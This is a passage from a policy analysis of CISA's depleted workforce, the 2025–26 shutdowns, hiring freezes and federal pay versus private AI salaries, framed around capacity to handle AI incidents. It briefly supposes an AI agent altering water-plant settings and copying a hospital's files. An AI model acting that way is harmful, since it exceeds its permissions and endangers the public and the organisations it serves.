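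The hiring has been slow. On 9 June, Andersen expected to have about 180 tentative offers out by the end of the month, according to MeriTalk. In late August it was still unclear whether any of the 329 planned hires had started work. By September, about 250 people, three-quarters of the target, had offers and were waiting for final steps such as security clearances. Nearly six months after its approval, the plan had added few people, if any, to the teams doing the work.

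Mullin expected hiring the 600 recruits he asked for in June to take roughly 12 months, or longer, once the Senate confirmed a director, with "significant strides in the first three months". He didn't say whether the 600 included Andersen's 329. His target of around 2,800 staff suggests they did, since 2,200 plus 600 is 2,800.

Reaching that target would take more than 600 recruits, because CISA must also replace people who leave. If 7.5% of its 2,200 staff leave in an ordinary year, it needs about 165 recruits to stay the same size and about 765 to grow by 600 in a year. At that rate, the 250 recruits waiting in September would make it only 85 people larger after a year. Even with 2,800 staff, the agency would be 500 short of its size in January 2025.

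CISA's funding is also uncertain. While Mullin was promising 600 recruits, the administration proposed eliminating about 870 positions in its fiscal 2027 budget request. The House Appropriations Committee instead advanced a bill that would give CISA about $400 million more than the White House had requested, with $31 million set aside for critical hires. If each new employee costs $200,000 a year with benefits, $31 million would pay for 155 people, about half of the 329. By August, neither chamber had voted on the funding.

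Recruits may also hesitate. Richard Forno, who helps run a cybersecurity institute at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told Bhakta that the treatment of federal employees made government very unlikely to attract cyber professionals. The 250 offers suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for people willing to accept one, but they don't show whether the recruits have as much experience as the people they replace. Many of those who left were senior and mid-level officials, and CISA can't rebuild their contacts with utilities and state governments just by filling their posts.

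Andersen told reporters in September that CISA was giving priority to jobs in its operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications divisions, and to field staff in the regions. He also preferred people with broad knowledge of infrastructure to advisers who know a single sector, because "I need people that can pivot from day to day" (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*).

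This makes sense for a small agency. The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so placing one specialist for each in all ten regions would take 160 people, nearly half of the planned hires. Most of those specialists would have little to do on an ordinary day.

CISA's staff losses would matter in an incident that affects machinery, such as an AI agent changing the settings at a water treatment plant. A generalist can help the plant contain the intrusion but may not know whether the water is safe. Some of the federal agencies CISA relies on for that expertise have also faced cuts. The administration's 2026 budget request would have reduced the Energy Department's office for cybersecurity and emergency response from 96 employees to 66.

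CISA's workload has grown in the meantime. During the war with Iran, it and the FBI have been helping utilities deal with cyberattacks that affected at least 12 states. President Trump's AI order of June 2026 also gave CISA a role in defending the country against advanced AI, and Andersen said it would change the minimum skills CISA's staff need. In August he said the agency was "ruthlessly prioritizing", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

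In October CISA published a strategy for the years to 2030 with three aims, "defend, harden, prevail". It calls for a review of whether the agency's existing capabilities can meet them (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). The review and the progress reports run on a yearlong schedule (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*), so CISA chose its 329 critical jobs before it had finished assessing what it lacked. Because teams were already short of people, waiting for the review would probably have been worse, but the agency may find in 2027 that it has hired for the wrong gaps.

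Michael LoSapio, the nominee for CISA director who would lead the rebuilding, is not in place. Trump nominated him in November, when he was an executive at the software company Palantir. At his Senate hearing, LoSapio avoided questions about staffing and budget (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*), but he promised to return with a "gap analysis" of what the cuts had left (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*).

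Senators from both parties then planned to put holds on the nomination, which slow or block a vote, after LoSapio denied that rioters had attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Because Mullin tied the 600 jobs to having a confirmed director, the holds could delay the hiring of responders who have nothing to do with the dispute.

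### What the Government Accountability Office would have to measure

The evidence so far favours Thompson's view of CISA over Gottumukkala's. Services that other organisations relied on have shrunk or ended, including some that helped them prepare for incidents, and the department itself now says CISA needs more people. But nobody has shown that the agency responds more slowly or less well when a victim calls, which is the claim that matters most for AI incidents.

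The GAO review that House Democrats requested might not show how long victims waited for help. In their letter, which the Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw published in August 2026, they asked how the workforce has changed over five years, how CISA's programmes changed and what effects the agency and its partners have noticed, what data CISA uses to plan its workforce, and whether its staffing plans match its mission. The GAO could answer all four questions without measuring those waits. In August it was still deciding whether to take on the work.

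A study of the effects would need the same measures for 2024, before the cuts, and for 2026. The most useful would be:

- the time from a victim's first call to the first help from a technical specialist
- the number of requests for help that CISA declined or never answered
- the number of threat hunts, and how long intruders had been inside a network when hunters found them
- the number of ransomware warnings sent, and the share that arrived before the attack

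CISA helped about 4,000 victims in 2025, but judging that result requires knowing how many asked for help. It would be a good result if 4,200 had asked and a poor one if 8,000 had. The GAO would also have to count the victims who stopped asking, because a county that no longer knows anyone at CISA may not call. These victims would not appear in CISA's records, but a survey of state governments and utilities could find them.

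The hardest part would be separating the effect of staff losses from other causes. The funding lapse of 2026 stopped much of CISA's work for 76 days, so the GAO would have to leave that period out or analyse it separately. It would also have to set aside changes that came from spending decisions, such as the end of support for the states' information-sharing centre. Comparing teams within the agency would help separate staff losses from rising threats. If teams that lost half their people slowed down a great deal and teams that lost a tenth did not, rising threats alone would be an unlikely explanation, provided that demand rose similarly for both.

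The GAO would need staff numbers by job and experience, including contractors, because an agency can replace lost employees with contractors or lose both at once, as CISA appears to have done. It would also need to know how many people at CISA can examine an AI system after something has gone wrong, a number no one has published for any year. If there were only a handful in 2024, restoring the old workforce would still leave CISA short of the people it needs for AI incidents.

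## What shutdowns and hiring freezes do to a response team

While CISA was losing a third of its staff, two long shutdowns sent most of the remaining employees home for weeks, and a government-wide hiring freeze made it harder to replace those who left. A shutdown stops most of an agency's current work, while a freeze lets that work continue but shrinks the agency as people leave.

### How a lapse works

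Congress approves most agencies' money one year at a time. If the money runs out before Congress approves more, the Antideficiency Act requires agencies to stop the affected work and furlough the staff who do it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026). "Exempt" staff work as normal because their pay comes from money that hasn't run out, such as fees or multi-year funds. "Excepted" staff have no current funding but keep working under a legal exception, usually the one for emergencies that threaten life or property. They are paid only once Congress acts.

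The Department of Homeland Security's *Procedures Relating to a Lapse in Appropriations* (2025) limits the exception to cases where the danger is real rather than speculative, and so imminent that the work can't wait. The test applies to each task, so a threat hunter may chase an intruder through a power company's network but may not do a routine check of another company's defences. Furloughed employees may not volunteer, because their unpaid work could break the law.

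Hiring and contracts stall because each new salary or purchase commits money the agency doesn't have. Under the department's plan, its agencies must postpone new employees' start dates until the lapse ends, and they can't use lapsed money to sign, extend or renew contracts unless the contract supports excepted work. A continuing resolution, which provides temporary funding, lets agencies pay everyone again, but it still restricts hiring, training and purchasing, and agencies generally can't start new projects under it.

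Much of the work on an AI incident could fail the test of imminent danger. If an AI agent is still copying a hospital's files, responders can plausibly treat it as an emergency. Once the company has switched the agent off, responders still have to find out why it copied the files and whether it would do so again. That work looks more like research, which the department normally suspends during a shutdown.

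### The shutdowns of 2025 and 2026

DHS went through three funding lapses in seven months. One lasted only three days, including a weekend, but the other two were the longest shutdowns of any department since the modern budget process began in 1974.

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 October to 12 November | 14 February to 30 April |
| Length | 43 days | 76 days |
| Who lost annual funding | The whole government | DHS only |
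| CISA staff, by the latest count before the lapse | 2,540 | 2,341 |
| Staff CISA planned to keep at work | 889 (35%) | 888 (38%) |

The figure of 1,453 furloughed CISA employees in 2026 is the difference between the last two numbers in the spring column. Both are planned numbers from Gottumukkala's (2026) testimony, *Potential DHS Shutdown Impacts*, given three days before the lapse began. They were roughly right, since Andersen told Congress in March that about 40% of the workforce was excepted, which would leave about 1,400 people furloughed.

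CISA planned to keep almost exactly the same number of people in both shutdowns, although its staff had shrunk by about 200 between the two counts. Cybersecurity Dive took the autumn figures from the lapse plan of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the Congressional Research Service found that DHS never updated the plan during the 2026 fiscal year. The emergency work may have needed the same number of people whatever the agency's size, or nobody may have revised the estimate.

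Furloughed staff were back at work by mid-April, although the spring lapse did not end for CISA until 30 April. On 3 April President Trump had told DHS to pay all its employees from a $10 billion fund that Congress had approved for border security. The fund covered only salaries. Any other spending at CISA needed a legal exception, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026).

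If CISA furloughed 1,453 people for eight weeks, it lost about 11,600 person-weeks of work. At 44 working weeks a year, that is a year's work for roughly 260 people, though many of those furloughed were not technical staff. On the same assumptions, CISA lost nearly as much work in the autumn shutdown. That estimate is probably a little high because the count of 2,540 was four months old when the shutdown began.

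Agencies also need time to recover after a shutdown. The Coast Guard's vice commandant told Congress that each day of a shutdown takes two and a half days to make up, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *TSA, Coast Guard, CISA, FEMA Underscore Long-Term Damage* (2026). If CISA recovered at the same rate, it would have been catching up until early November. But the estimate was about planning for big events such as the World Cup, and the official who gave it was asking for money.

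The autumn shutdown was shorter but affected more of the bodies that would handle an AI incident. It cut off annual funding for NIST, which houses the centre that tests advanced models. Much of NIST's work is research and standards, which seldom meet the imminent-danger test, so the government was probably short of model evaluators and cyber responders at the same time. By the spring lapse, Congress had funded NIST for the year, so its evaluators could keep working.

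### What the excepted staff kept going

CISA furloughed a larger share of its staff than any other operational agency in DHS. Henry Cuellar, the senior Democrat on the House panel that funds DHS, answered warnings about the shutdown by saying that 90% of the department would keep operating, CyberScoop reported. That was about right for DHS as a whole, which planned to furlough 8.4% of its staff, but most DHS employees are border, airport and law enforcement officers.

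CISA kept its emergency functions running. It planned to keep its round-the-clock operations centre open, respond to imminent threats, share information about incidents and software flaws, and run the security services that other agencies use. In April, during the lapse, CISA joined other agencies in warning American organisations to check their networks for hackers linked to Iran, as MeriTalk reported.

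*CISA Navigates DHS Shutdown With Reduced Staff* (SecurityWeek, 2026) reported that CISA would keep working on its list of software flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Gottumukkala told Congress on 11 February that the agency had added 257 flaws since the start of the administration, and Andersen gave a total of 292 on 25 March. The agency therefore added 35 flaws in six weeks, nearly all of them during the lapse. That is almost six a week, compared with fewer than five a week before.

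The list is weak evidence about harder work, because maintaining it may take only a few people and attackers largely determine how many flaws go on it. In written testimony in *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps*, which also includes testimony from the acting head of airport security, McNeill (2026), Andersen listed incident response among the operations that the lapse had delayed. He said the software that watches federal computers for intruders kept running, but staff could do less about what it found. This reduced ability to respond matters more than the list for AI incidents, which need people to examine systems and help victims. Andersen didn't say how many victims had waited, or for how long.

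Preventive work suffered most. CISA paused security assessments, training and exercises, along with most of its meetings with companies. Gottumukkala had warned that a funding lapse would also stop the agency from developing cybersecurity guidance. The AI control incident practices that CISA published with NIST and the NSA in October 2026 are such guidance, so a shutdown during their development could have delayed them.

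The lapse also paused work on the pending CIRCIA reporting rule, and CISA cancelled all seven public meetings it had scheduled about the rule. The rule first missed a target date in the month the autumn shutdown began, and it missed a second just after the spring shutdown ended. The shutdowns can't explain the whole delay, though, since the rule was still unfinished six months later.

Some of the paused work had already shrunk for other reasons. In MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*, Walkinshaw pointed out that the administration had cut CISA's staff and closed its advisory committees and information-sharing centres long before the lapse. The Congressional Research Service found that across DHS it was sometimes unclear whether an activity had stopped because of the lapse or because of other orders.

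DHS's plan includes a procedure for recalling furloughed employees in an emergency. In October 2013 FEMA recalled 200, although President Obama said that more than half would soon go back on furlough. Recall is less useful when someone first has to examine an odd set of logs to find out whether there is an emergency.

### Whether shutdowns make people leave

CISA leaders have given one example, the six resignations in a single day, but no totals. Andersen said the resignations came from technical experts "in places like our threat [hunting team]", so the six may have belonged to several teams. At its usual attrition rate, CISA would lose about 15 people a month, so six in a day is a lot, though Andersen chose which day to mention.

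The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, has published better figures. McNeill testified that about 1,110 screening officers left during the 43-day shutdown, 25% more than in the same weeks of 2024. That implies about 220 extra departures, or under half a percent of the TSA's staff. Comparing with the previous year accounts for seasonal patterns but not for other changes in 2025, such as the administration's wider effort to shrink the federal workforce.

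The TSA's figures for 2026 are less alarming than McNeill made them sound. The agency lost around 460 officers between mid-February and 24 March, or about 12 a day. It had lost about 26 a day in the autumn shutdown and about 21 a day in the same weeks of 2024, when there was no shutdown. The 2026 rate may be lower because the agency counted departures differently, or because the people most likely to quit had already gone. Either way, the total of 460 doesn't show that the second shutdown caused officers to leave.

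Airport screeners are also a poor guide to what threat hunters will do. Many screeners live paycheque to paycheque, so missing one may quickly force them to quit. Threat hunters may have more savings, but they can also find better-paid jobs elsewhere.

CISA's headcount isn't evidence of a mass exit either. Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026) reports that the agency had 2,341 employees in February and roughly 2,200 in November, a drop of about 140. If 7.5% of staff leave in an ordinary year, an agency of that size would lose about 130 people in nine months if it hired nobody. Ordinary departures without replacement could therefore explain nearly all of the decline. But the November figure is rough, and Mullin could not give the committee an exact number. One small team could also have had serious losses that barely changed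 the total.

The number of people who left during the autumn 2025 shutdown would overstate the effect of missed pay, because some of them didn't choose to leave. DHS laid off some CISA employees that October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland's Cybersecurity Agency* (2025). The department could have made those layoffs at another time.

Some damage may take longer to appear. Andersen told The Record that technical people would stop seeing CISA as a good place to work and that recruiting would become harder. This prediction is plausible, especially after three lapses in one fiscal year, but the best evidence so far is about recruits CISA wanted and could not bring in.

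### Recruits lost to shutdowns and freezes

On 20 January 2025, President Trump froze federal civilian hiring. Agencies could not fill vacant posts or create new ones, with exceptions for the armed forces, immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. Some people who had accepted jobs but not yet started lost their offers. An exemption allowed an agency to hire but didn't require it to, so even a cyber job that counted as national security could stay empty.

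Trump extended the freeze until October 2025, then replaced it with a system in which senior officials at each agency approve its hiring. The autumn shutdown had already begun by then, and after it ended, CISA ran on temporary funding until funding lapsed again. From January 2025 to the end of April 2026, the agency was always under a hiring freeze, in a shutdown or on temporary funding.

The shutdown also delayed hiring that both parties' negotiators had agreed to fund. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported that the spending agreement they released in January 2026 included money for CISA to fill "critical" posts. A dispute over immigration enforcement then held up DHS funding for three months. At the end of March, DHS approved CISA's plan to hire 329 people, but the agency could not yet bring them in. HSToday's *CISA Begins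 Hiring Push for 329 Employees* reported that recruitment had officially begun by June. The funding lapse explains that delay, but not why recruits with offers still had no start dates in September.

These delays also affected students in CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, a government program that covers tuition and a stipend for people studying cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. In return, they must work for the government for as long as they received the scholarship. If they don't find a qualifying job within 18 months of graduating, the scholarship becomes a loan that they must repay in full.

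As agencies hired fewer people in 2025, many CyberCorps graduates could not find the jobs they had promised to take. The federal personnel office announced a "mass deferment" of their deadlines that November, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025). CISA then offered about 100 internships for the summer of 2026. At a virtual job fair in February, it warned applicants that it could not hire anyone until it had funding, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*.

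In April CISA cancelled its CyberCorps summer internships. One official apologised to students for giving them "the run-around" for the second year running, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internship hiring amid DHS shutdown* (2026). CISA had already called its furloughed employees back, but a spokesperson said it was "still restricted in hiring new employees".

The evidence that shutdowns interrupt recruitment is much stronger than the evidence that they make people quit. CISA cited the funding lapse in writing when it cancelled internships, and the number cancelled is known. But CISA also said it was still using CyberCorps graduates to fill critical posts, and the personnel office expected to place nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months. If it did, the shutdown only delayed hiring for most of these recruits, though some may have taken private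 jobs in the meantime.

CyberCorps also shows that low pay is not the only reason technical posts are empty. Its students had already agreed to work for the government, and would have to repay their scholarships if they didn't, but the government could not give many of them jobs.

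## Why technical posts stay empty: pay and hiring rules

The CyberCorps students wanted government jobs, but the government couldn't hire them. Experienced people often don't want the government jobs open to them. GAO has long described a "persistent shortage" of cyber and IT professionals in the federal government, and the usual explanation is that private employers pay more. The size of the pay gap depends a great deal on the private employer.

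### What the jobs pay

In February 2026 CAISI advertised for a computer scientist to write guidelines on testing AI models and securing AI agents, work close to what an AI incident would require. The notice, NIST's *AI Standards Architect* (2026), listed a salary of $85,447 to $187,093 a year, a wide range because it covers two levels of seniority.

Most CISA staff are on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. *Mission Engineer*, a current notice from the Office of Personnel Management for a Pentagon engineer, lists a salary of $143,913 to $187,093 in Washington. It equates the job with GS-14, a senior specialist's grade. A CISA specialist at GS-14 in Washington would earn about the same, before any bonus.

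In its 2025 recruitment notices, AISI offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. Salaries advertised by the EU AI Office that year ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, Transformer reported, though EU staff pay little tax.

Published figures for private employers are less precise. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of information security analysts at about $125,000 in 2024, and the best-paid tenth earned more than about $186,000, but those figures cover analysts at every kind of employer. For AI companies, Salvador and colleagues rely on Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, and those who report may not be typical.

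| Employer | Yearly pay of technical staff |
|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $85,000–$187,000 |
| CISA, senior specialist in Washington, 2026 | $144,000–$187,000 |
| AISI, 2025 | $87,000–$193,000 |
| EU AI Office, 2025 | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed |
| US information security analysts, 2024 | median about $125,000 |
| Leading AI companies, software engineers | median over $500,000 |

### One salary against several rivals

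This example assumes that an analyst earns $150,000 at a US agency, has no partner or children, and would receive half of an AI company's $500,000 package in shares. The tax rates below are rough averages that combine income, payroll and state taxes.

| Job | Yearly pay | Tax | Left after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | $150,000 | 30% | $105,000 |
| Typical security analyst | $125,000 | 28% | $90,000 |
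| Security analyst at the edge of the top tenth | $186,000 | 31% | $128,000 |
| AI company, if the shares become worthless | $250,000 | 34% | $165,000 |
| AI company, if the shares keep their value | $500,000 | 40% | $300,000 |

The federal job pays $15,000 a year more than the typical security job and $23,000 less than the well-paid one, but its retirement benefits narrow the second gap. A federal employee earns a yearly pension of about 1% of salary for each year worked, so one year at $150,000 adds $1,500 a year in retirement, or $30,000 over twenty years. The employee contributes about $6,600 towards it, and the government adds up to $7,500 to a savings account. After subtracting the employee's contribution, the benefits are worth up to $31,000 for each year of work. They are worth much less in today's money to someone thirty years from retiring, and many private employers contribute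 to savings too, so the federal job and the well-paid security job are roughly level overall.

However, employees qualify for the federal pension only after five years of service. Someone who leaves after two years gets the savings but no pension.

No plausible pension would make up the difference in pay between the government and the AI company. The analyst would take home $60,000 a year more at the company even if its shares became worthless, and $195,000 more if they kept their value. An engineer who already works at such a company may give up even more by leaving, because companies usually hand over shares in stages over several years.

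According to Salvador and colleagues, agencies can already offer bonuses of up to 25% of basic pay, or 50% with OPM's approval, as long as total pay stays under about $250,000. A 25% bonus would raise the analyst's pay from $150,000 to $187,500, which is about what the best-paid tenth of security analysts earn but still less than half the AI company's package. OPM can also approve "critical position pay" above that limit.

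In Brussels, the comparison depends even more on tax. If an official kept 80% of a $100,000 salary and someone at a private firm kept 55%, the firm would have to pay about $145,000 to match the official's $80,000 in take-home pay. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn.

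Broader research on federal pay finds the same pattern. A 2024 Congressional Budget Office report compared federal employees with private employees of similar education, experience and occupation. Federal employees with a doctorate or professional degree earned nearly 30% less in wages, and a little over 20% less when benefits were included. Those who had not studied beyond high school earned more than their private counterparts. Federal pay therefore falls short at the top of the scale, where model evaluators are. But the highly educated group also includes doctors and lawyers, and the data are from 2022, before AI companies began competing so hard for researchers, so the gap for an AI specialist is probably wider now.

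### From notice to first day

Pay affects whether people apply for a job, but hiring them can then take most of a year. Under the ordinary federal rules, personnel staff check that applicants qualify, score and rank them, give military veterans priority, and send a list to the manager, who interviews and chooses. This takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI.

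If the job involves classified information, the agency then investigates the candidate's background before granting a security clearance. LawAI estimates that this takes two to six months or more, depending on the level of clearance and on complications such as foreign business ties.

Direct-hire authority and "Schedule A", both exemptions from the ordinary hiring rules, let an agency skip ranking candidates, so selection may take only a few weeks. An interim clearance lets the recruit start work before the background investigation is finished. The table uses 30 days for selection under one of these exemptions and another 30 for an interim clearance.

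| | Ordinary hiring | Streamlined hiring | Streamlined, with interim clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to offer | 100 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Offer to first day | 60–180 days | 60–180 days | 30 days |
| Total | 160–280 days | 90–210 days | 60 days |
| First day at work | July to November | May to August | April |

Streamlined hiring shortens the analyst's wait by 70 days, but most of the remaining wait is for the clearance. Most hiring reforms speed up the choice of candidates, so they can shorten the whole process by only a quarter to a half.

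The ordinary figures may overstate the wait, because some agencies count part of the background check in their time to hire. FedAgent's *DHS Needs Better Processes to Hire Priority Staff* reports that the GAO found some agencies within the Department of Homeland Security measured time to hire from when they advertised the job, and others from when an application arrived. Comparing those totals therefore does little to show which agency hires faster.

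Recruit counts also show the clearance delay. In August 2022, a new DHS hiring system had about four people at work and 17 more in background checks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022). Four years later, roughly 250 CISA recruits were awaiting clearance, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026).

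Agencies can't drop background checks, because responders handle victims' private data and sometimes secret intelligence. They could issue more interim clearances. LawAI says agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because officials overestimate the chance that the full investigation will end in refusal. It suggests that staff need to know their leaders will back them. Agencies can also accept clearances that other agencies have granted. The GAO found problems with how DHS tracks those transfers, so the department may not know how much time they save.

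### Who may apply, and at what grade

Citizenship rules keep some qualified people from applying at all. The Pentagon notice is open only to US citizens and nationals, and it requires a clearance for top-secret intelligence. The citizenship restriction hurts AI recruitment because a large share of the AI researchers working in the United States come from abroad.

The European Commission hires only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he doubted any firm rule required this balance and thought it more likely "an implicit political desire". Even an informal preference can delay a hire. If a team of four already has two French members and the best candidate is French, the manager may wait for someone else. Because the preference is unwritten, nobody can measure how often it causes such delays.

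Citizenship shrinks the EU's pool in another way. Siddhi Pal, the Interface researcher who called the pool of European AI talent very small, said many of these people move to the United States for higher pay or choose European cities with large AI industries, such as London and Paris. The EU would therefore have to persuade some of those who stayed in Europe to move to Brussels as well as accept the salary.

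Fixed grades also exclude people who lack the required education. CAISI's notice required a bachelor's degree in computer science, or another bachelor's degree with 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing, including some calculus, so a skilled hacker without a degree could not get the job. CAISI used direct-hire authority for this post, citing "a severe shortage of candidates", but that authority changes only how an agency chooses among qualified applicants, not who counts as qualified.

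The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025, tried to avoid this. Fortune (2025) reported that it required no degree or minimum experience and offered salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. But the agencies that hire its fellows may set criteria for particular jobs. The Pentagon notice is a Tech Force notice, and it lists an engineering degree first among its basic requirements.

Rules on shares can deter people who have cleared every other barrier. Federal employees may not take part in decisions that would affect their finances, and an engineer from an AI company may hold shares in the company whose incident needs investigating. Tech Force expects fellows from partner companies to take unpaid leave or resign, and to keep shares they have already been promised, but ethics officials may have to decide case by case. A response team would want senior engineering managers in charge, and LawAI thinks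 the uncertainty matters most for them because they have the most to lose.

### The Department of Homeland Security's separate pay system

DHS has tried to fix both pay and the hiring process. In 2014 Congress allowed it to build its own personnel system for cyber staff, outside the General Schedule. The resulting Cybersecurity Talent Management System judged applicants on skill instead of credentials and paid closer to market rates. Its ordinary pay range went up to the vice president's salary, then $255,800.

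DHS took seven years to launch its cyber talent management system, in November 2021, and the first employee hired through it started in May 2022, Government Executive (2022) reported. DHS had hoped to make 150 offers in the first fiscal year but made only 21 hires, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). Total hires reached about 80 by April 2023.

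By May 2024, DHS had received nearly 25,000 applications, made more than 345 offers and put 189 people to work, its chief information officer told Congress (Hysen (2024), in *Testimony of Eric Hysen*). That is about one recruit for every 130 applications. The department then had more than 8,000 cyber staff and nearly 2,000 cyber vacancies, so in two and a half years the new system had brought in fewer than a tenth as many people as the department still needed.

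Most of those 25,000 applicants may have been unsuitable, but Hysen said the department had a pool of more than 1,000 people who had passed its assessments and whom it was free to select. Hiring them all could have filled about half of its vacancies, if their skills matched the posts. Higher pay had attracted candidates, but DHS then left them waiting. Hysen conceded that the launch took too long, that hiring had missed the department's targets, and that vetting "sometimes sets the pace".

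The department's inspector general later reported that the system had hired only several hundred people against an estimate of 2,000, according to FedAgent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*. The inspector general blamed inconsistent hiring across the department, pay gaps with the private sector and complex clearances. The list doesn't show how much each mattered. Pay probably mattered least for this system, since its purpose was to pay more. But over half of the recruits were at entry or developmental level, and senior experts may have found even the higher salaries too low.

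A smaller effort went faster. In February 2024 DHS announced an AI Corps of 50 people. By late June it had received more than 6,000 applications, seven people had started, and 19 more were in the process of joining. Together they made up about half the target in under five months, which is respectable for a government and suggests that a team can get through the same checks more quickly when it has the attention of the department's head.

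### Tech Force and War Force

Tech Force set out to hire about 1,000 people by September 2026 for terms of up to two years. Salvador and colleagues report that more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. OPM finds and assesses candidates centrally, but each agency hires them and pays them out of its own budget.

OPM had hired about 200 people by May, and 10 of them had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That was half the programme's target, two months after the deadline. Kupor, OPM's director, said the programme was "going really well".

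Even so, Tech Force has been the quickest of the recent schemes. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in about a year, and DHS brought in 189 through its pay system in two and a half years. Tech Force brought in 440 between June and November. Candidates were not scarce, at least on paper, with 70 expressions of interest for each person now at work.

Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that joining takes a long time even after Tech Force has found a candidate. Pete Waterman, who runs the federal programme that approves cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that giving veterans priority had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave over the post.

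The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which the government ended in 2025, also chose finalists centrally and left agencies to hire them. LawAI found that over its last ten years about half of the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some finalists probably took other work while they waited. Tech Force also makes agencies cover the cost themselves, which could deter those with the least money to spare.

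War Force is the Pentagon branch of Tech Force and pays $125,776 to $197,200, according to MeriTalk. Applications closed on 10 July 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours* quotes a defence official who said the hundreds of engineers would be in addition to Tech Force's 1,000. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes only a campaign to attract "hundreds of highly qualified applicants". Neither the Pentagon nor OPM seems to have published how many people have started.

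Neither programme is recruiting mainly for AI incidents. Tech Force's listed work includes building applications and modernising data, but LawAI notes that it doesn't include evaluating advanced models. War Force engineers will work with military units. Perhaps a few dozen of the 500 Tech Force engineers have skills that a response team could borrow, but that is a guess.

The two-year term limits what the programmes can add. At 1,000 recruits a year, Tech Force would level off at about 2,000 people, and half of them would leave every year. If recruits need six months to learn an agency's systems, they spend a quarter of their term becoming fully useful, compared with a sixteenth for a permanent employee who stays for eight years.

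Agencies may extend the Pentagon's appointments to four years, and LawAI recommends letting fellows move to permanent posts without competing against the public, as Peace Corps volunteers can. In November a House member introduced a bill to speed up that move (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). It would cost little and would keep people who already have a clearance, so agencies would not have to repeat the slowest part of hiring.

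### Why AISI grew faster than the AI Office

AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, and the EU AI Office had just over 125 that autumn. It is tempting to credit AISI's freedom from ordinary civil service rules, as its chair does. But AISI differed from the AI Office in at least five ways that could each have helped it hire:

- It paid more, especially at senior levels.
- For many technical roles it could hire people of nearly any nationality.
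- Its starting budget was more than double the AI Office's.
- It was in London, where many AI researchers already lived.
- It offered research on advanced models, while the AI Office offered the job of enforcing a law.

AISI and the AI Office differ in five ways, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. AISI also opened earlier, in November 2023, while the AI Office opened in mid-2024. By the dates of those counts, AISI had added about 12 people a month and the AI Office about eight, so AISI's lead in hiring speed was smaller than its lead in size.

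The budgets alone could account for the difference in size. According to Transformer, AISI began with $135 million and the AI Office with $55 million. That works out to 1.9 employees per million dollars at AISI and 2.3 at the AI Office, so the AI Office hired more people for its money despite the rules said to constrain it. The comparison is crude, because AISI spent heavily on things other than salaries and the budgets may cover different periods.

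AISI's flexibility is clearer from whom it hired than from how many. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI early on, while the AI Office spent more than a year without a lead scientific adviser. The AI Office attracted some good people to its safety unit, including Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI, although staff were also moving the other way.

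Comparing posts within one body would be more informative than comparing the two bodies. AISI accepts applicants of most nationalities for "many" technical roles, which implies that some are restricted. AISI has the dates needed to check whether its restricted posts took much longer to fill than similar unrestricted posts at the same salary. If they did, nationality rules would be the likely reason.

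### Why people stay or leave

Recruiting does little good if existing staff keep leaving, and the evidence on why technical staff stay is poor. Hysen told Congress in June 2024 that 94% of the staff hired through DHS's pay system stayed for two years, compared with 80% in the technology industry. The 94% is probably the share of everyone hired since the launch who was still there, including many who had joined only months before. It can't be a true two-year rate, because a rate of 94% requires at least 16 people and hardly anyone could have completed two years by then. The first recruit started in May 2022, and only about four had started by that August.

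CISA's retention incentive gave some groups an extra 10% of salary and people with rare skills 20% to 25%, according to MeriTalk. It cost more than $138 million between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general found that CISA had paid $21,000 to $25,000 a year to employees without critical cyber skills and had kept no proper records of who received what (Smalley, in *DHS inspector general*).

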